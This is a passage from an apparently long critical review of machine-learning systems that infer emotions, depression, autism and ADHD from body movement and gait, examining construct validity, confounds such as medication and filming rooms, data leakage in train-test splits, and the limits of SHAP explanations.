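DIEM-A, a newer dataset, is a harder test. Arzate Cruz, Gkikas and Asadi (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Body-Based Emotion Recognition with Lightweight Temporal Convolutional Networks*, used its recordings of 97 Asian performers acting 12 emotions, including jealousy, guilt and pride. They tested their models only on performers who were not in the training data. The best model chose the right emotion 27.11% of the time, compared with 8.33% for guessing. Nishida and Ishiguro (2026), in *Orthogonal Ensembles and Tested Explanations for Performer-Independent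 Body-Motion Emotion Recognition*, combined eleven models and reached 37.50% accuracy on 18 new performers, winning a performance award in that year's DIEM-A challenge.

| Dataset | What the label records | New people in the test? | Accuracy | Always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWalk and older recordings (Randhavane and colleagues) | Online raters' average judgement | Not ensured | 80.07% | About 32% |
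| E-Gait (Zhou and colleagues) | Raters' majority vote | Not stated | 90.37% | About 53% |
| DIEM-A (Nishida and Ishiguro) | Emotion the performer acted | Yes | 37.50% | About 8% |

Twelve emotions are harder to tell apart than four, so new performers account for only part of the drop. But smaller studies show that testing on new people does lower accuracy. Lu and colleagues list an experiment with five people in which accuracy fell from 91.8% to 84.6% when the researchers tested the system on a person left out of training. In another, it fell from 62.3% to 54.2%.

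A plausible explanation from Nishida and Ishiguro is that every performer has personal habits of movement, and two people acting the same emotion can differ as much as one person acting two emotions. A system that has no earlier data on Ana cannot distinguish a slow pace caused by sadness from her usual walk.

### Do bodies express emotions consistently?

These results relate to an older dispute about whether each emotion has a characteristic expression. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that a few basic emotions, such as happiness, anger and fear, have facial expressions that people everywhere recognise. *From seeing to showing*, a review of research on emotional expression, suggests that the dominance of this theory may have led researchers to concentrate on how people perceive expressions instead of how they produce them. Datasets labelled by onlookers also emphasise perception.

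Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues challenged the theory in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the evidence on faces. They accept that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But scowling is not a reliable sign of anger, because angry people often do something else. It is also not specific to anger, since people scowl while concentrating, for example. They add that researchers have not sufficiently accounted for culture and context, and conclude that nobody can confidently infer a person's emotion from facial movements alone.

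Even people trying to convey an emotion vary a good deal in how they express it. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers also judged the photographs differently depending on whether they saw the scenario.

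Much of this argument also applies to bodies. Lu and colleagues describe a study in which 16 people walked fastest when happy or angry and slowest when sad. Speed can therefore help separate energetic states from subdued ones, but it is much less useful for telling pleasant states from unpleasant ones. Ana might also be hurrying because she is late. The variation among performers in DIEM-A points to the same lack of reliability that Barrett and colleagues found in faces. The evidence also comes from narrow groups. One often-cited early study of gait and emotion examined ten female undergraduates. Onlookers' labels can also introduce racial bias.

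However, the body sometimes reveals emotions that the face does not. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that pride and shame are expressed in the body but not the face, and that recognising jealousy and envy may depend on context. Randhavane and colleagues cite a study of tennis players in which the body helped to show whether a reaction was positive or negative when the face alone did not. The study is good evidence that bodies carry emotional information. But it covers only strong reactions during a match, and only whether they were positive or negative, so it offers little support for inferring a specific emotion from an ordinary walk.

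Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, propose an alternative to matching a whole face against a template. They argue that parts of an expression reflect how a person appraises a situation, and that observers infer these appraisals before they name an emotion. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, want researchers to study genuine expressions in context and across the whole moving body.

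Computer scientists have tried to account for context. *Unlocking the Emotional World of Visual Media* (2023), a survey, cites two well-known examples. EMOTIC is a collection of photographs of people in everyday scenes, labeled by observers who could see the whole scene. EmotiCon is a system that analyzes a person's face and body together with the surroundings and the people nearby. Defenders of this approach can accept much of what Barrett and colleagues say about isolated movements and still argue that software should use context, as people do when they interpret one another.

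This is a reasonable reply, and context probably does improve the guesses. A teacher who knew about the exam would be less inclined to think Ana content. But EMOTIC's labels still record perceived emotion, so a higher score on it shows closer agreement with observers. Using context also reduces privacy. Developers often promote skeleton sequences as protecting privacy because they leave out the face and the room, but a context-aware system has to put such information back. In a preliminary trial by Nishida and Ishiguro, a general-purpose model that interprets images could not reliably infer emotions from skeletons shown without a face or a scene.

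Body movement therefore carries some information about emotion, but the evidence does not justify telling Ana or her school what she feels. Arzate Cruz and colleagues likewise advise using their own technology only as a supporting signal and keeping it out of high-stakes settings such as policing, healthcare diagnosis and educational assessment. European Union law also bans schools from using most systems that infer emotions.

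### Slowed and restless movement in depression

Depression is a stronger case for movement analysis because a change in movement is one of its nine diagnostic symptoms. The DSM-5 calls this psychomotor agitation or retardation, or restlessness or slowing that other people can observe nearly every day. *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (Song, Huo and colleagues, 2025) lists related signs, including a slumped posture, a lowered head, fewer gestures in conversation and frequent touching of one's own face or body.

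Software that measures slowing can therefore measure a symptom directly, as software that counts fidgeting does for ADHD. But a person needs only five of the nine symptoms for a diagnosis, so many people can meet the criteria without any visible change in movement. Others are agitated instead of slowed. A system that associates depression with slow walking could miss both groups.

Liu and colleagues cite early papers, going back to 2000, which report that depressed people walk slowly, swing their arms less, move their heads less and have altered posture. One of these papers, by Michalak and colleagues in 2009, also found a similar gait in healthy people whom the researchers had put into a sad mood. That makes the results more convincing as a sign of low mood but less useful for diagnosis, since a healthy person having a bad week could walk much like someone with depression.

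Depth cameras later allowed such measurements without markers on the body. According to Lu and colleagues, one group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences related the rhythms of walking to levels of depression. Another examined 12 features, such as walking speed, stride length and the vertical movement of the head. More recent systems feed the skeleton sequence into a neural network, sometimes along with the walker's outline. Findings from adults may not apply to teenagers, however. Liu and colleagues note that motor abnormalities can emerge during development.

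### A study of depressed adolescents

The corridor study by Liu and colleagues, published in October 2026, is one of the most detailed studies of young people. They recruited participants aged 14 to 20 through the clinical psychology ward of a hospital in Shandong, China, and used Hamilton scale scores to divide them into three groups: 39 were healthy, 41 had mild depression and 39 had moderate to severe depression. The depressed participants met the DSM-5 criteria, were in a current episode and had received no treatment for 14 days. The researchers excluded people with other major psychiatric disorders or serious physical disease.

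Each participant walked a 15.5-metre corridor route twice at their own pace. Three depth cameras recorded the positions of 32 joints, and the researchers kept only the stretches in which the person faced the camera. They trained a neural network to sort the participants into the three groups. They divided the participants into five sets and tested the network on each set after training it on the other four, so nobody appeared in both the training and test data at once.

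The network placed 90 of the 119 participants (75.63%) in the correct group. Always choosing the largest group would have been right about 34% of the time.

| Group on the Hamilton scale | Labelled healthy | Labelled mild | Labelled moderate to severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (39) | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| Mild depression (41) | 5 | 26 | 10 |
| Moderate to severe depression (39) | 3 | 6 | 30 |

With the two depressed groups combined, the network correctly identified 72 of 80 depressed participants (90% sensitivity) and 34 of 39 healthy ones (87% specificity). It was much worse at judging severity. The AUROC was about 0.89 for the moderate-to-severe group and 0.90 for the healthy group, but only 0.73 for the mild group. Liu and colleagues point out that people with mild depression may be the most important group for early identification.

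Several hand-defined features showed the same pattern. Across all participants, those with higher Hamilton scores tended to swing their left arm less (a correlation of −0.73), move their pelvis more slowly (−0.64) and bend their elbows through a smaller range (−0.63). Step length and stepping rate did not correlate with the scores to a statistically significant degree.

These are strong correlations for behavioural research, but they may arise partly because the scale itself measures movement. Two of the Hamilton scale's 17 items concern slowed and agitated behaviour, and the psychiatrist rates them partly by watching the patient. A patient can therefore get a higher depression score just by moving slowly. The researchers could test this by removing the two items and repeating the analysis.

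The published accuracy may also be too high. For each test set, Liu and colleagues kept the version of the network with the highest evaluation accuracy, but they don't describe a separate group of participants for choosing it. If they used the test participants, the reported accuracy would be inflated. The network correctly classified only four more participants than the best standard model, and the researchers say this does not show that it is superior.

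The researchers also acknowledge that all the participants came from one centre, and that they did not test the network on an independent group or compare it with clinicians or existing questionnaires. They did not adjust for age, although the healthy participants were older on average. They conclude that the findings do not support using the system for diagnosis, triage or treatment decisions.

### Other reasons for a slow walk

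Medication is an obvious alternative explanation for a difference in gait, because some psychiatric drugs cause stiffness or restlessness. Requiring 14 days without treatment reduces this problem but does not remove it, because fluoxetine, an antidepressant often prescribed to adolescents, can remain active in the body for several weeks. The requirement also means the results may not apply to the many patients who are taking medication when a clinician sees them.

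Sleep is harder to account for because a bad night can make anyone sluggish, but insomnia is also a symptom of depression, and three of the Hamilton scale's items cover it. Body size is similarly difficult. Song and colleagues report that changes in appetite and weight often accompany depression and that obesity and depression can reinforce each other. Liu and colleagues expressed arm swing in body lengths, which helps adjust for height but not weight. Their description of the participants includes age, sex and Hamilton score, but not weight, fitness or sleep.

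Pain and fitness could also affect how people move. Excluding people with serious disease still leaves some who have a sore knee or get little exercise, and depression may itself have made a teenager unfit. Carrying everyday objects also changes how people move. Randhavane and colleagues assume that walkers are not carrying a suitcase or a phone, but Ana would probably have at least a school bag.

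People may also walk differently when they know someone is watching. In the adolescent study, a clinician stood at each end of the corridor to show participants where to turn and to keep them safe. A self-conscious teenager might hold their arms stiffly. If patients on a psychology ward felt more self-conscious than the healthy volunteers, some of the difference in arm swing could come from the test itself. The study has no recordings of participants who were unaware of the cameras, and making such recordings would raise problems of consent.

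Statistical adjustment would not fully solve these problems. Poor sleep, weight change and inactivity can be part of depression, so adjusting for them could remove some of what the researchers want to detect. A more useful test would compare depressed adolescents with others who are tired, unfit or in pain but not depressed. School nurses and family doctors would need to tell these groups apart far more often than they would need to distinguish depressed patients from people screened for good health.

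### What one walk can show about several weeks

A single measurement can reveal a lasting state if the measured quantity changes little from day to day. One measurement is usually enough for an adult's height but often not for blood pressure. Liu and colleagues have no data on test-retest reliability, which is how closely a person's results agree when the test is repeated, so it is unclear whether a depressed adolescent who walks slowly one day also does so a few days later.

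The network received less than two seconds of each walk, while a diagnosis of depression requires symptoms lasting at least two weeks. Song and colleagues note that most systems judge depression from a recording of less than half an hour, although behaviour over several weeks may be a more reliable indicator. A recording of Ana on the day of the exam might capture her disappointment, her low week, her attempt to look cheerful or some mixture of these. Recordings on many ordinary days would help separate a passing feeling from a lasting change, but would require much more surveillance.

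Following one patient through treatment may be a more realistic use, because comparing a patient's walk with their own earlier walks avoids many of the differences between people. The adolescent study provides little evidence for this use, since it measured each participant at only one point in time. The strong correlations also came mainly from differences between the three groups. Within the mild group, none of the 15 hand-defined features was significantly related to the Hamilton score. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the range of scores was narrow and each group was small. They may be right, but a system for monitoring treatment would have to detect changes about as small as the score differences within a group.

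## Whether a movement score measures the condition

A score can predict something without measuring it. In a primary school, shoe size predicts vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but a school that used shoe size to assess vocabulary would underrate well-read children with small feet. Similarly, if a movement score accurately predicts a diagnosis of autism or depression, that accuracy does not show whether the score measures the condition or only something correlated with it.

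Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users claim it measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) distinguish it from predictive accuracy in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation shows that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. A psychologist could test the anxiety interpretation by checking whether the scores also predict sweating when the threat is financial, and whether they are unrelated to career aims.

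Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. A toddler's head movements could be a valid sign that the child has lost interest in a film but a poor measure of autism. Messick describes two ways an interpretation can fail. The test may leave out important parts of the construct, as a walking test for depression leaves out hopelessness, or it may pick up something unrelated, such as a sore knee.

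Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence that an interpretation is sound.

| Evidence | What it means | What it would require of an autism movement score |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent validity | The score agrees with other measures of the same construct | Clinicians and parents also see more autistic traits in children whose scores point to autism |
| Discriminant validity | The score does not simply follow some other construct | Clumsiness, ADHD, age or intellectual ability does not explain the score |
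| Incremental validity | The score adds to what people already know | It improves on the questionnaire that a clinic already uses |
| Test-retest reliability | The same person gets a similar score on another occasion | A child's result this week resembles last week's |

The evidence that movement scores measure a condition is mixed. Scores on CAMI, an imitation game, agreed with examiners' ratings of autistic children but not with their parents' ratings. For the tablet app SenseToKnow, adding a parent questionnaire more than doubled the estimated share of flagged toddlers who are autistic. A clinic that already uses the questionnaire would instead want to know how much the app adds to it.

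Conventional psychological tests often have the same gaps. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### The steps from a score to a condition

Anyone who treats a high movement score as a sign of autism, ADHD or depression relies on an argument like this:

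1. Groups with and without the condition move differently.
2. The difference is specific to the condition.
3. The training label captures the condition.
4. The model uses that difference and not something correlated with it.
5. The difference holds across settings and time.

Therefore a high score indicates the condition.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion is only probable, because the groups overlap. Accuracy in a single study is not enough to establish any of the premises, since a model can separate two groups of videos by something other than movement.

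Still, the evidence that groups move differently is good, particularly for autism. *SHAP-based explainable AI framework for autism severity classification using 3D motor biomarkers* (Fırat, 2026) lists earlier experiments that used movement to classify people as autistic or not, with accuracies from 73% to 96.7%. The highest figure comes from an experiment with only 30 participants. Another, with 136 participants, used ordinary video and pose estimation and reached 80.4%. Torres, Travers and colleagues (2025), in *Autism*, introduce a collection of 28 articles on movement and sensation, several of which report differences. In one, autistic children copying a wrist rotation turned their wrists less far and less symmetrically than other children. In another, neurotypical adults with more autistic traits moved more idiosyncratically, so the difference may be one of degree that extends well beyond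 people with a diagnosis.

### Movement difficulties in other conditions

Many children who are not autistic also move unusually. Children with developmental coordination disorder (DCD) have much poorer coordination than other children their age, and may struggle to catch a ball or write by hand. The DSM-5 estimates that 5% to 6% of children aged 5 to 11 have DCD. The experiments with CAMI, reaching movements and SenseToKnow had no separate comparison group of children with DCD, so they cannot show how often the software would mistake DCD for autism.

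A movement score could often mistake developmental coordination disorder (DCD) for autism. *Autism spectrum disorder* (Frith, 2026) cites an autism rate of 1 in 57 among schoolchildren in the United Kingdom, or about 18 in every 1,000. The same 1,000 children would include about 50 with DCD. If a score flagged 80% of the autistic children and half of those with DCD, it would pick out about 14 autistic children and 25 with DCD, leaving aside children who have both. Any false alarms among the other children would add to the total.

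ADHD causes a similar problem, and CAMI distinguished autistic children from those with ADHD less well than from neurotypical children. Torres and colleagues point out that since the DSM-5, autism diagnoses have increasingly included people who also have ADHD or related movement conditions such as Tourette's syndrome. Frith cites an American database of more than 150,000 cases in which 74% of autistic people had at least one other condition. A movement pattern found in an "autism group" may therefore come from another condition that many of its members have.

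Intellectual disability is even harder to rule out, because children who have it often learn to walk, catch and draw late. The CAMI researchers excluded these children, so nobody knows how the game would score a child who has an intellectual disability but is not autistic.

Developers have some evidence that their scores reflect autism rather than general motor ability or ADHD. Among autistic children, general motor ability did not predict CAMI scores once the analysis accounted for autism severity. In the latest SenseToKnow research, nearly all the measured features were associated with autism and none with ADHD. A sign can also be useful without being specific. A fever shows that a child is ill but not which illness the child has, and an unusual movement score might likewise show that a child needs a developmental assessment.

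That would be useful, but reporting "autism", as a product might, is a more specific claim. To support it, researchers would need to give the same task to children with autism, ADHD, DCD and intellectual disability, matched for age and, as far as possible, developmental level.

### Labels that already include the movement

Some of the reference standards that systems learn from already include the movement that the system measures. A DSM-5 diagnosis of autism requires social communication difficulties and at least two of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour, one of which covers repetitive movement. During the ADOS-2, the examiner also scores hand mannerisms. If software counts hand flapping and its results agree with the ADOS-2, some of that agreement comes from measuring the same flapping twice. The Hamilton depression scale has the same problem.

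Torres and colleagues describe a team that recorded people's movements during the ADOS-2 itself and used the recordings to automate the diagnosis, cutting the test from an hour to about ten minutes. A quicker ADOS-2 would help families on a waiting list. But agreement with the ADOS-2 cannot show that the ADOS-2 is right, and the quick version would probably repeat its errors. *Autism-like phenomenology in functional neurological disorder in the social-media era* (2026) warns that the instrument may miss some autistic people, especially girls and women who have learned to copy their peers and hide their distress.

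Cronbach and Meehl described this difficulty long before computer vision, using the example of a psychologist who checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's rating. The psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. The rating is treated as the correct answer, but like the test, it is based on a small sample of behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that if the two agree, they probably reflect some common factor, but that neither should be used as the standard for judging the other.

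Developers might reply that every new instrument has to start from an imperfect standard. Cronbach and Meehl accept this and use the thermometer to show how an instrument can become more accurate than the standard it was first checked against. People used to judge temperature by touch, and they trusted the mercury thermometer at first only because it roughly agreed with touch. They now trust the thermometer when the two differ, because different observers got the same reading, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading each time, and a theory of moving particles eventually explained why mercury expands.

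Researchers have not yet shown that movement scores measure autism itself. Software can count movements more consistently than human observers can, but no one has found a regularity that appears more clearly in the scores than in clinicians' judgements. Researchers also have no agreed theory of why autism should affect movement in a particular way, and they still disagree about whether autistic movement is more random or more predictable.

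Researchers could easily test some of the circularity. They could remove the movement items from the reference standard, have clinicians diagnose children without seeing the behaviour that the software analyses, or compare the scores with something outside the diagnostic criteria, such as how much support a child needs at school two years later.

### The dispute over what counts as autism

Even accurate diagnoses from different years may not be comparable if the definition of the condition has changed. Whitehouse, Uljarevic and Trembath (2026), in *As definition of autism expands*, recall that three decades ago clinicians diagnosed autism in people with limited speech and highly repetitive behaviour. The diagnosis now also covers people who live independently. Frith cites a Swedish study in which the share of autistic people with an intellectual disability fell from 55.8% in 2001 to 6.7%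 in 2020. Classifiers trained on diagnoses from 2001 and from 2020 would therefore learn from very different groups of people, though both would return the label "autism".

Frith, a psychologist who has studied autism since 1966, argues that the definition of autism has become too wide. In Frith's view, clinicians have lowered the threshold by relying on self-report and accepting that people can mask their symptoms. Frith also cites research in which people diagnosed in childhood differed genetically from those diagnosed later, whose genetic profile was more closely related to ADHD, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Frith proposes splitting the spectrum into at least two groups, which no longer appear to share the core features of autism.

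IFLScience's *Autism Diagnosis Risks “Losing Its Meaning," Says Veteran Researcher* (2026) describes widespread pushback. The National Autistic Society's *Our response to Professor Dame Uta Frith's new paper* (2026) attributes the rise in diagnoses to greater awareness and calls ideas about subtypes "entirely theoretical". *‘The true me’* (2026) cites an estimate that 55% of autistic people without an intellectual disability in the United Kingdom have no diagnosis, which suggests that diagnosis still misses people. *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* (2026) takes a position between the two sides, describing the category as "semantically unstable" and reporting misdiagnosis in both directions.

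The genetic findings are the strongest part of Frith's case, but they do not rule out autism in the group diagnosed later. One condition can have several causes, and people with milder difficulties would tend to be diagnosed later anyway. Frith's argument also weakens most movement research less than it weakens research on adults, because the participants in the movement studies were mostly children diagnosed early, and Frith expects the core features to remain detectable in that group.

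The disagreement matters for movement scores whichever side is right. Cronbach and Meehl argue that people cannot jointly validate a test unless they share roughly the same theory of the construct. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean assault and another includes hidden hostility, the first can conclude that a test doesn't work while the second concludes from the same evidence that it does. Frith and the National Autistic Society could accept every number in a movement study and still disagree about whether the score measures autism.

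According to Veit's *The Essence of Autism* (2026), the researchers Mottron and Bzdok want future work to concentrate on "frank" autism, the clearest cases, which experts believe they can recognise within moments of meeting someone. This would probably make video classifiers more accurate, since people who look autistic to an expert may well look distinctive on camera. But the classifiers would be learning to reproduce experts' first impressions. Veit and the philosopher Robert Chapman object that expert agreement about how people appear does not establish what autism is.

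In some cases there may be no right answer for a classifier to learn. Aftab (2026), in *The Unbearable Blurriness of Autism*, compares certain patients' symptoms to a heavily pixelated photograph that software can sharpen into several plausible faces, though sometimes there was never a real face behind the blur. A classifier still has to give such a patient a score, and a score of 0.81, for example, would look as precise as it would for a clear case.

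### Difference and deficit

Some autistic researchers object to the more basic assumption that moving differently means moving badly. A low CAMI score shows that the child's movements differed from the avatar's, but calling this an imitation deficit adds a judgement about how the child ought to move. Messick treats such judgements as part of validity because a construct's name carries values that affect how people use the score.

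The autistic researcher Steven Kapp has criticised labels that rank autistic people by severity. In *Profound Concerns about "Profound Autism"* (2023), he reviews evidence that people who speak little or not at all can communicate, especially with a responsive partner, and argues that they need nonverbal tests that let them show their strengths. The review covers communication and thinking, not movement software, but its concern about unsuitable tests also applies to movement scores. A child who cannot follow an avatar's dance may get a low score because the task demands fast, precise movement, and that score would be weak evidence of what the child understands.

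In *why autism is not a spectrum*, Farahar (2026), another autistic academic, agrees with Frith that the idea of a spectrum has failed, but for a different reason. Farahar argues that people have always pictured the spectrum as a straight line from severe to mild, which doesn't show anything about how a particular person lives. A severity index calculated from movement places people on that same line.

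Repetitive movement can also have a purpose. Torres and colleagues describe research that used the repetitive movements, or stimming, of three non-speaking autistic children as the starting point for shared play with their mothers, involving touch and music. The children's range of gestures grew and their interactions with their mothers improved. Three families are too few to support a general claim about therapy, but a system that counts flapping would record these movements as symptoms and miss what they meant to the child and mother.

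A fair reply to this criticism is that some differences do make life harder, since the collection that Torres and colleagues introduce also links autistic children's motor skills to their everyday living skills. Frith reports that parents and carers of people with the greatest needs are upset when others celebrate autism as a superpower, and argues that campaigners cannot reject the idea of a disorder while using a diagnosis of one to claim support. A difference can be disabling at a particular school or job without being a fault in the person, so Frith's argument is too hasty, but families do need a way to describe difficulty.

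A camera can show that a child moves differently from most others. Whether this is a problem depends on things like whether the child can button a coat, gets hurt or wants help. The movement score does not establish any of these, so an assessment should require separate evidence of difficulty.

### A classifier that recognises the room

Suppose researchers film 100 autistic children in a clinic and 100 other children in a school hall. They train a classifier on some of the videos, and it classifies all the rest correctly. The researchers then discover that the clinic's camera was mounted higher on the wall, which makes legs look shorter, and that the classifier has learned to recognise the clinic from this difference. Using skeleton sequences would not necessarily have prevented this, because the camera's position can affect the coordinates even after the software has discarded the background.

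If an autistic child now walks through the school hall, the label changes to "not autistic", though nothing about the child has changed. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the score, so perfect agreement is not enough. Autism affects the score here only because the researchers used the diagnosis to decide where each child walked, not because of how the child moved. That effect disappears if they assign the rooms differently.

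Cronbach and Meehl expect a test to match group membership only roughly, because people in different groups overlap on almost any psychological attribute. A perfect match can be a sign that the test has picked up something other than the attribute it is meant to measure.

Real datasets can come close to this example. In the research by Aslam and colleagues on repetitive movement, all the comparison clips used in training came from a single recording of one child. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023) used photographs of the retina, not movement, in *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*. According to a description quoted in an online discussion, *AI-screened eye pics diagnose childhood autism with 100% accuracy*, the photographs of autistic participants date from April to October 2022, and those of the comparison group from December 2007 to February 2023. These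 different dates don't prove that the system learned to recognise differences in equipment or procedure, but with accuracy of 100%, that would be the first thing to check.

### What an explanation of the model can show

Developers often use explanation methods to find out what a model relies on. One of the best known, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It divides the difference between the model's average output and one child's score among the features. If the average is 0.50 and a child scores 0.80, SHAP might attribute 0.20 of the difference to the range of the wrist and 0.10 to the height of the knee. Each feature's share is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the features could enter the calculation.

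SHAP can expose a bad model. If it attributed the model's predictions mostly to a timestamp, the researchers would know something had gone wrong. In the filming-room example, though, it might attribute them to the distance between elbow and foot, which a reader could easily mistake for a discovery about autistic movement. SHAP would have described the model correctly, but it can't show why the distance differs between the groups.

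Fırat's research shows how far such an interpretation can go wrong. Fırat used a public dataset of 50 typically developing children, 50 with moderate autism and 9 with severe autism. The dataset's creators filmed the children with severe autism by phone in clinics because they could not set up the depth camera there, so these nine lacked the 463 movement features available for the other children. Fırat created artificial values for them by averaging the moderate group's values and adding random noise.

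The model correctly labelled all four artificial "severe" test cases. SHAP ranked the distance between the left elbow and left foot as the most important feature behind the label, and Fırat concluded that severe autism has "a distinct and homogeneous motor phenotype". No child with severe autism contributed movement data to this finding, and the apparent homogeneity may just come from the averaging. Fırat states that the severe data were artificial and that the result has no clinical validation, but still interprets the rankings as facts about how severely autistic children move.

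The published explanation also contains numbers that cannot be right. For one artificial case, the model's output rose from a starting value of 0.325 to 0.704, so the SHAP contributions should add up to 0.379. The five largest that Fırat lists add up to more than 17, with no significant negative ones to offset them. The listed numbers may be feature values misread from the chart.

A better check is to change the suspected cause and see whether the model's labels change. Researchers could film the same children in both rooms, swap the cameras, or mask the elbow and foot. If the labels change with the room, the model fails, however sensible its explanation looks.

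### Other days and other places

How stable a score should be depends on what it is meant to measure. Autism is lifelong, so an autism score should change little from one week to the next. A sadness score should fall when the person cheers up. A depression score should stay about the same through a good afternoon but fall as the person recovers. Cronbach and Meehl make the general point that high stability can count for or against a test, depending on the theory behind it.

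Repeating a test after deliberately changing something may be more informative than repeating it unchanged. If a passing influence causes large swings in the score, the score is a weaker measure of what the person is usually like. A sad mood, for example, can make a healthy person walk much like someone with depression. Experiments could test the same child when rested and when tired, or with a familiar examiner and with a stranger.

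Practice may also affect the score, and its effect is worth testing. Cronbach and Meehl distinguish coaching that improves the underlying ability from coaching that only improves the test result. A child who plays an imitation game every evening will probably get better at that game. If the child does not also find it easier to copy people elsewhere, the higher score is little evidence that their ability to imitate has improved.

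The setting matters too, as the contrast between the consulting-room videos and the imitation game suggests for ADHD. The DSM-5 requires several symptoms to be present in at least two settings, such as home and school, so a four-minute video from one room cannot show that this requirement is met. A developer could reasonably defend the construct by arguing that ADHD itself varies with the setting, but that would not justify testing in only one.

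### When prediction is enough

Developers of screening tools can object that most of this is irrelevant because a screening test only has to find the children who need an assessment, and the clinician can work out why. Cronbach and Meehl accept this reasoning for some tests. For example, an employer need not care whether workers can arrange blocks, as long as the block test predicts how well they do the job. Messick agrees that reading ability is a legitimate part of a test nominally about something else if the only aim is to predict performance on a task that requires reading.

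Despite the objection, a classifier that recognises the room fails even as a predictor. Researchers chose each child's room after they knew the diagnosis, but nobody yet knows a new child's diagnosis. If every new child goes to the clinic, the classifier will label them all autistic.

A score that does not measure the condition can still be useful for screening, and the case for using it is stronger when the cue is present before diagnosis. Suppose autistic toddlers turn their heads more often during a film simply because it bores them. Head movement would then be a poor measure of autistic movement, but it could still help to decide whom to assess. This argument reasonably applies to SenseToKnow, because its main trial recorded toddlers at routine check-ups and compared the results with later diagnoses. It holds only while the film, equipment and kind of check-up stay the same, and while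 a positive result leads only to an assessment.

A movement score may predict a diagnosis, but it is not a valid way to explain a child's behaviour, rank severity or track progress in therapy. A bored toddler may keep still when shown a better film, and a therapist tracking head movement would record this as an improvement in autism. A diagnosis also needs more than prediction, because it tells a family what the child has and influences the help the child receives.

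Pure prediction also has a practical weakness. Cronbach and Meehl note that test users often have to make forecasts about situations nobody has studied, and that this requires some understanding of what the test measures. If developers don't know why a score works, they cannot tell in advance whether it will still work with a new camera, a younger child or a different clinic, so they have to test it again each time.

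## Accuracy outside the study

Clinics read a published accuracy figure as a forecast of how well a system will work with children it has never filmed. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that the forecast is meaningful only if the test imitates clinical use, so the test data must differ from the training data in the same ways that future patients' data will. Movement research often breaks this rule, usually in ways that make a system look more accurate than it will be in use.

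### Clips of one child in both training and test data

Each child in a study usually contributes many clips, so researchers must choose whether to split the clips or the children between training and testing. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* calls these record-wise and subject-wise splitting. A record-wise split puts some of a child's clips in the training data and others in the test data. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model before the test.

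A dataset might contain 40 clips of an autistic boy, with 32 used for training and eight for testing. The skeleton sequences leave out his face but keep the proportions of his limbs and the way he holds his shoulders, so a model could learn to recognise him. Because all his clips are labelled "autism", that model would label the eight test clips correctly even if it had learned nothing about autism. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* explains that a record-wise test, which can put clips of the same person in both training and test sets, does not reveal this problem, but a subject-wise test, which keeps each person's clips in one set, does. Recognising children from the training data will not help a model assess the next child to visit the clinic, who will not be in that data.

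*On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) describes an extreme case of overlap between training and test data, from research on drones that recognise gestures. The developers appear to have pooled video frames of six people, then randomly assigned 90% to training and 10% to the test. Everyone in the test was therefore also in the training data, and most test frames were nearly identical to a neighbouring frame used in training. Assigning each person to either training or the test before extracting any frames prevents this.

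Researchers studying autistic movement have also split clips at random between training and test sets. Lemler, Kleber and colleagues (2025), in *Semi‐Automated Multi‐Label Classification of Autistic Mannerisms by Machine Learning*, trained a network to detect flapping and jumping in video of 52 autistic preschoolers. They cut 218 episodes of these movements into 930 fragments of 15 frames, or 0.6 seconds each, and added an equal number of fragments without these movements. Two cameras filmed every child from opposite sides, so a random split could have put pieces of the same flap, or two views of the same moment, in both the training and test sets. The team avoided this by keeping each child's clips together, and they list how four earlier teams split theirs.

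| Study | Data | How the researchers split it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwin and colleagues | Motion sensors worn by 6 autistic people | By person, with some limitations from overlapping time windows | 82.5% to 96.4% |
| Vyas and colleagues | Ten-second home videos | At random | 72.4% |
| Cook and colleagues | 68 YouTube videos | At random | 71% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 749 video sequences of autistic children | At random | 90.3% to 99.6% |
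| Lemler and colleagues | Video of 52 autistic children | By child | 70.2% |

These figures do not show how much the random splits raised accuracy, because the tasks differ. Zhang and colleagues asked their network to recognise actions such as sitting and standing, which is probably easier than spotting a flap. Two of the teams that split at random still reached only about 70%. But Zhang and colleagues' very high results are weak evidence that their network would work on a new child.

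Lemler and colleagues describe 70.2% as high accuracy, which is too generous. Their network detected 39% of the fragments with flapping and 10% of those with jumping. Only 390 of the 1,860 fragments contained jumping, so a program that never reported jumping would have been right about it 79% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the network. These results are still more useful to a clinic than higher ones from a random split, because the network was tested on children who were not in its training data.

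Leakage can also happen when no child appears in both the training and test sets. Researchers often start with hundreds of features and keep the few that best separate the groups. In a small study, some features will separate the groups by chance. If the researchers choose features using data from all the children, the test children have already influenced the model.

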